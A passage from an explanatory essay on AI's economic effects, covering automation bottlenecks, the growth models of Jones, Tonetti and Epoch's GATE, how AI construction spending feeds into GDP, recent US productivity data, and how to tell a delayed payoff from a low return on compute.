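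In economics, a weak link is a task that holds back the rest. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so Jones calculates that an infinite amount of it would make the country 2% richer. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones also estimates that replacing all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19%. That gain is between the two outcomes for the firm above, which doubles its output if its writers can switch tasks and gains nothing if they can't.

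These limits hold only while the list of automated tasks stays the same. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, their productivity growth through 2023 would have been 87% lower, even with machines improving as fast as they did.

A steady pace of automation can produce very uneven growth. Even if AI does a share s of the work instantly, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s), the same cap as in AI research. At that cap, raising s from 50% to 51% adds 2% to output, raising it from 90% to 91% adds 11%, and raising it from 98% to 99% doubles output.

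In Jones and Tonetti's full model, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if automation continues as it has across US business. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060. These dates are fragile because they depend on data about when firms automated each task, which the economists obtained by querying ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic".

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes these bottlenecks. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) emphasises the end of the process, when automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. According to the paper, slow automation is one of the more compelling objections to explosive growth but is unlikely to prevent it. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes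 a newer model in which fast enough automation can produce runaway growth despite bottlenecks.

Unlike these arguments, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) starts from investment. It simulates a loop in which spending on chips and research increases effective compute, more compute automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more spending. The cost of expanding factories and data centres quickly slows the loop, as do tasks that AI can't yet do. The overall exponent relating output to investment changes during the simulation, because each new task AI can do eases a bottleneck.

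*GATE* is useful for comparing assumptions, but it isn't independent evidence about the exponent, because the user chooses how much compute full automation requires and how easily one task can replace another. The model also leaves out data shortages, new kinds of work, and productivity growth from research unrelated to AI.

### Construction and productivity in 2026

AI investment affects GDP in two ways that forecasters often confuse. Building data centres immediately creates demand for construction and equipment, even if nobody ever uses the centres. AI can also raise productivity, but only if people use it to produce more with the same resources.

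Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* projects $10.3 trillion of spending on AI construction from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year. Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) puts current spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year.

The effect of this spending on GDP has been much smaller. By the third quarter of 2026, the spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but Furman assumes that imports make up three quarters of the excess. An imported chip adds nothing to GDP because it is counted as investment and then subtracted as an import. In a simulation with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, the building boom raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% when the rise in share prices was included.

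Early estimates often left out imports. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports that some credited AI spending with as much as 92% of US growth in 2025, while Goldman Sachs economists put the effect at "basically zero".

These figures contain almost no information about the value of AI's work. Furman calculates that if the boom and the related share gains ended, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year. A real productivity gain would continue after the construction ended.

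Signs of such a gain are faint. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that US output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports average growth of 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. But that period begins three years before ChatGPT's release, and Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that the pickup mostly reflects causes older than generative AI, which they find has had only small effects on productivity so far. Furman also sees signs of a gain but calls them debatable.

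*The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports that OpenAI alone reaches 2.5 million businesses, but Carollo and colleagues find that most US firms use AI lightly or not at all. In a 2025 McKinsey survey, mainly of large corporations, 80% of respondents saw no tangible effect of generative AI on company-wide earnings.

### A lag or a low exponent

Small gains so far could mean that the benefits are delayed or that the exponent is low. A delay is plausible because electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, according to Jones. Levanon, in *Economic Outlook*, expects the largest gains to come from redesigning how firms work, a process many firms have started but few have completed. Many data centres are also still under construction, so part of the investment can't have produced anything yet.

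The case for a low exponent rests on Merali's experiments, which found small gains per tenfold increase in compute, and on tasks that AI can't speed up. A lag doesn't easily explain these small gains, because the participants used the models immediately. But they had little time to reorganise their work, so the experiments would miss any gain that depends on reorganisation.

A low exponent slows the growth of economic value, while a lag only delays it. Suppose investment triples every year, the exponent is 0.5, and value responds after three years. Current value is then 3^(−1.5), or about a fifth, of what present investment will eventually produce, but it still grows 73% a year, as it would without the lag. With an exponent of 0.1, it would grow only 12% a year.

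If investment levelled off, growth would continue for three more years with a three-year lag, but would stop at once with a low exponent and no lag. National statistics are too noisy to show this difference while AI's contribution is small. Individual firms could provide clearer evidence, especially those that have already reorganised around AI. If such a firm switched randomly chosen teams to a better model, comparing their output with that of the other teams would help measure the exponent with much less interference from the lag.
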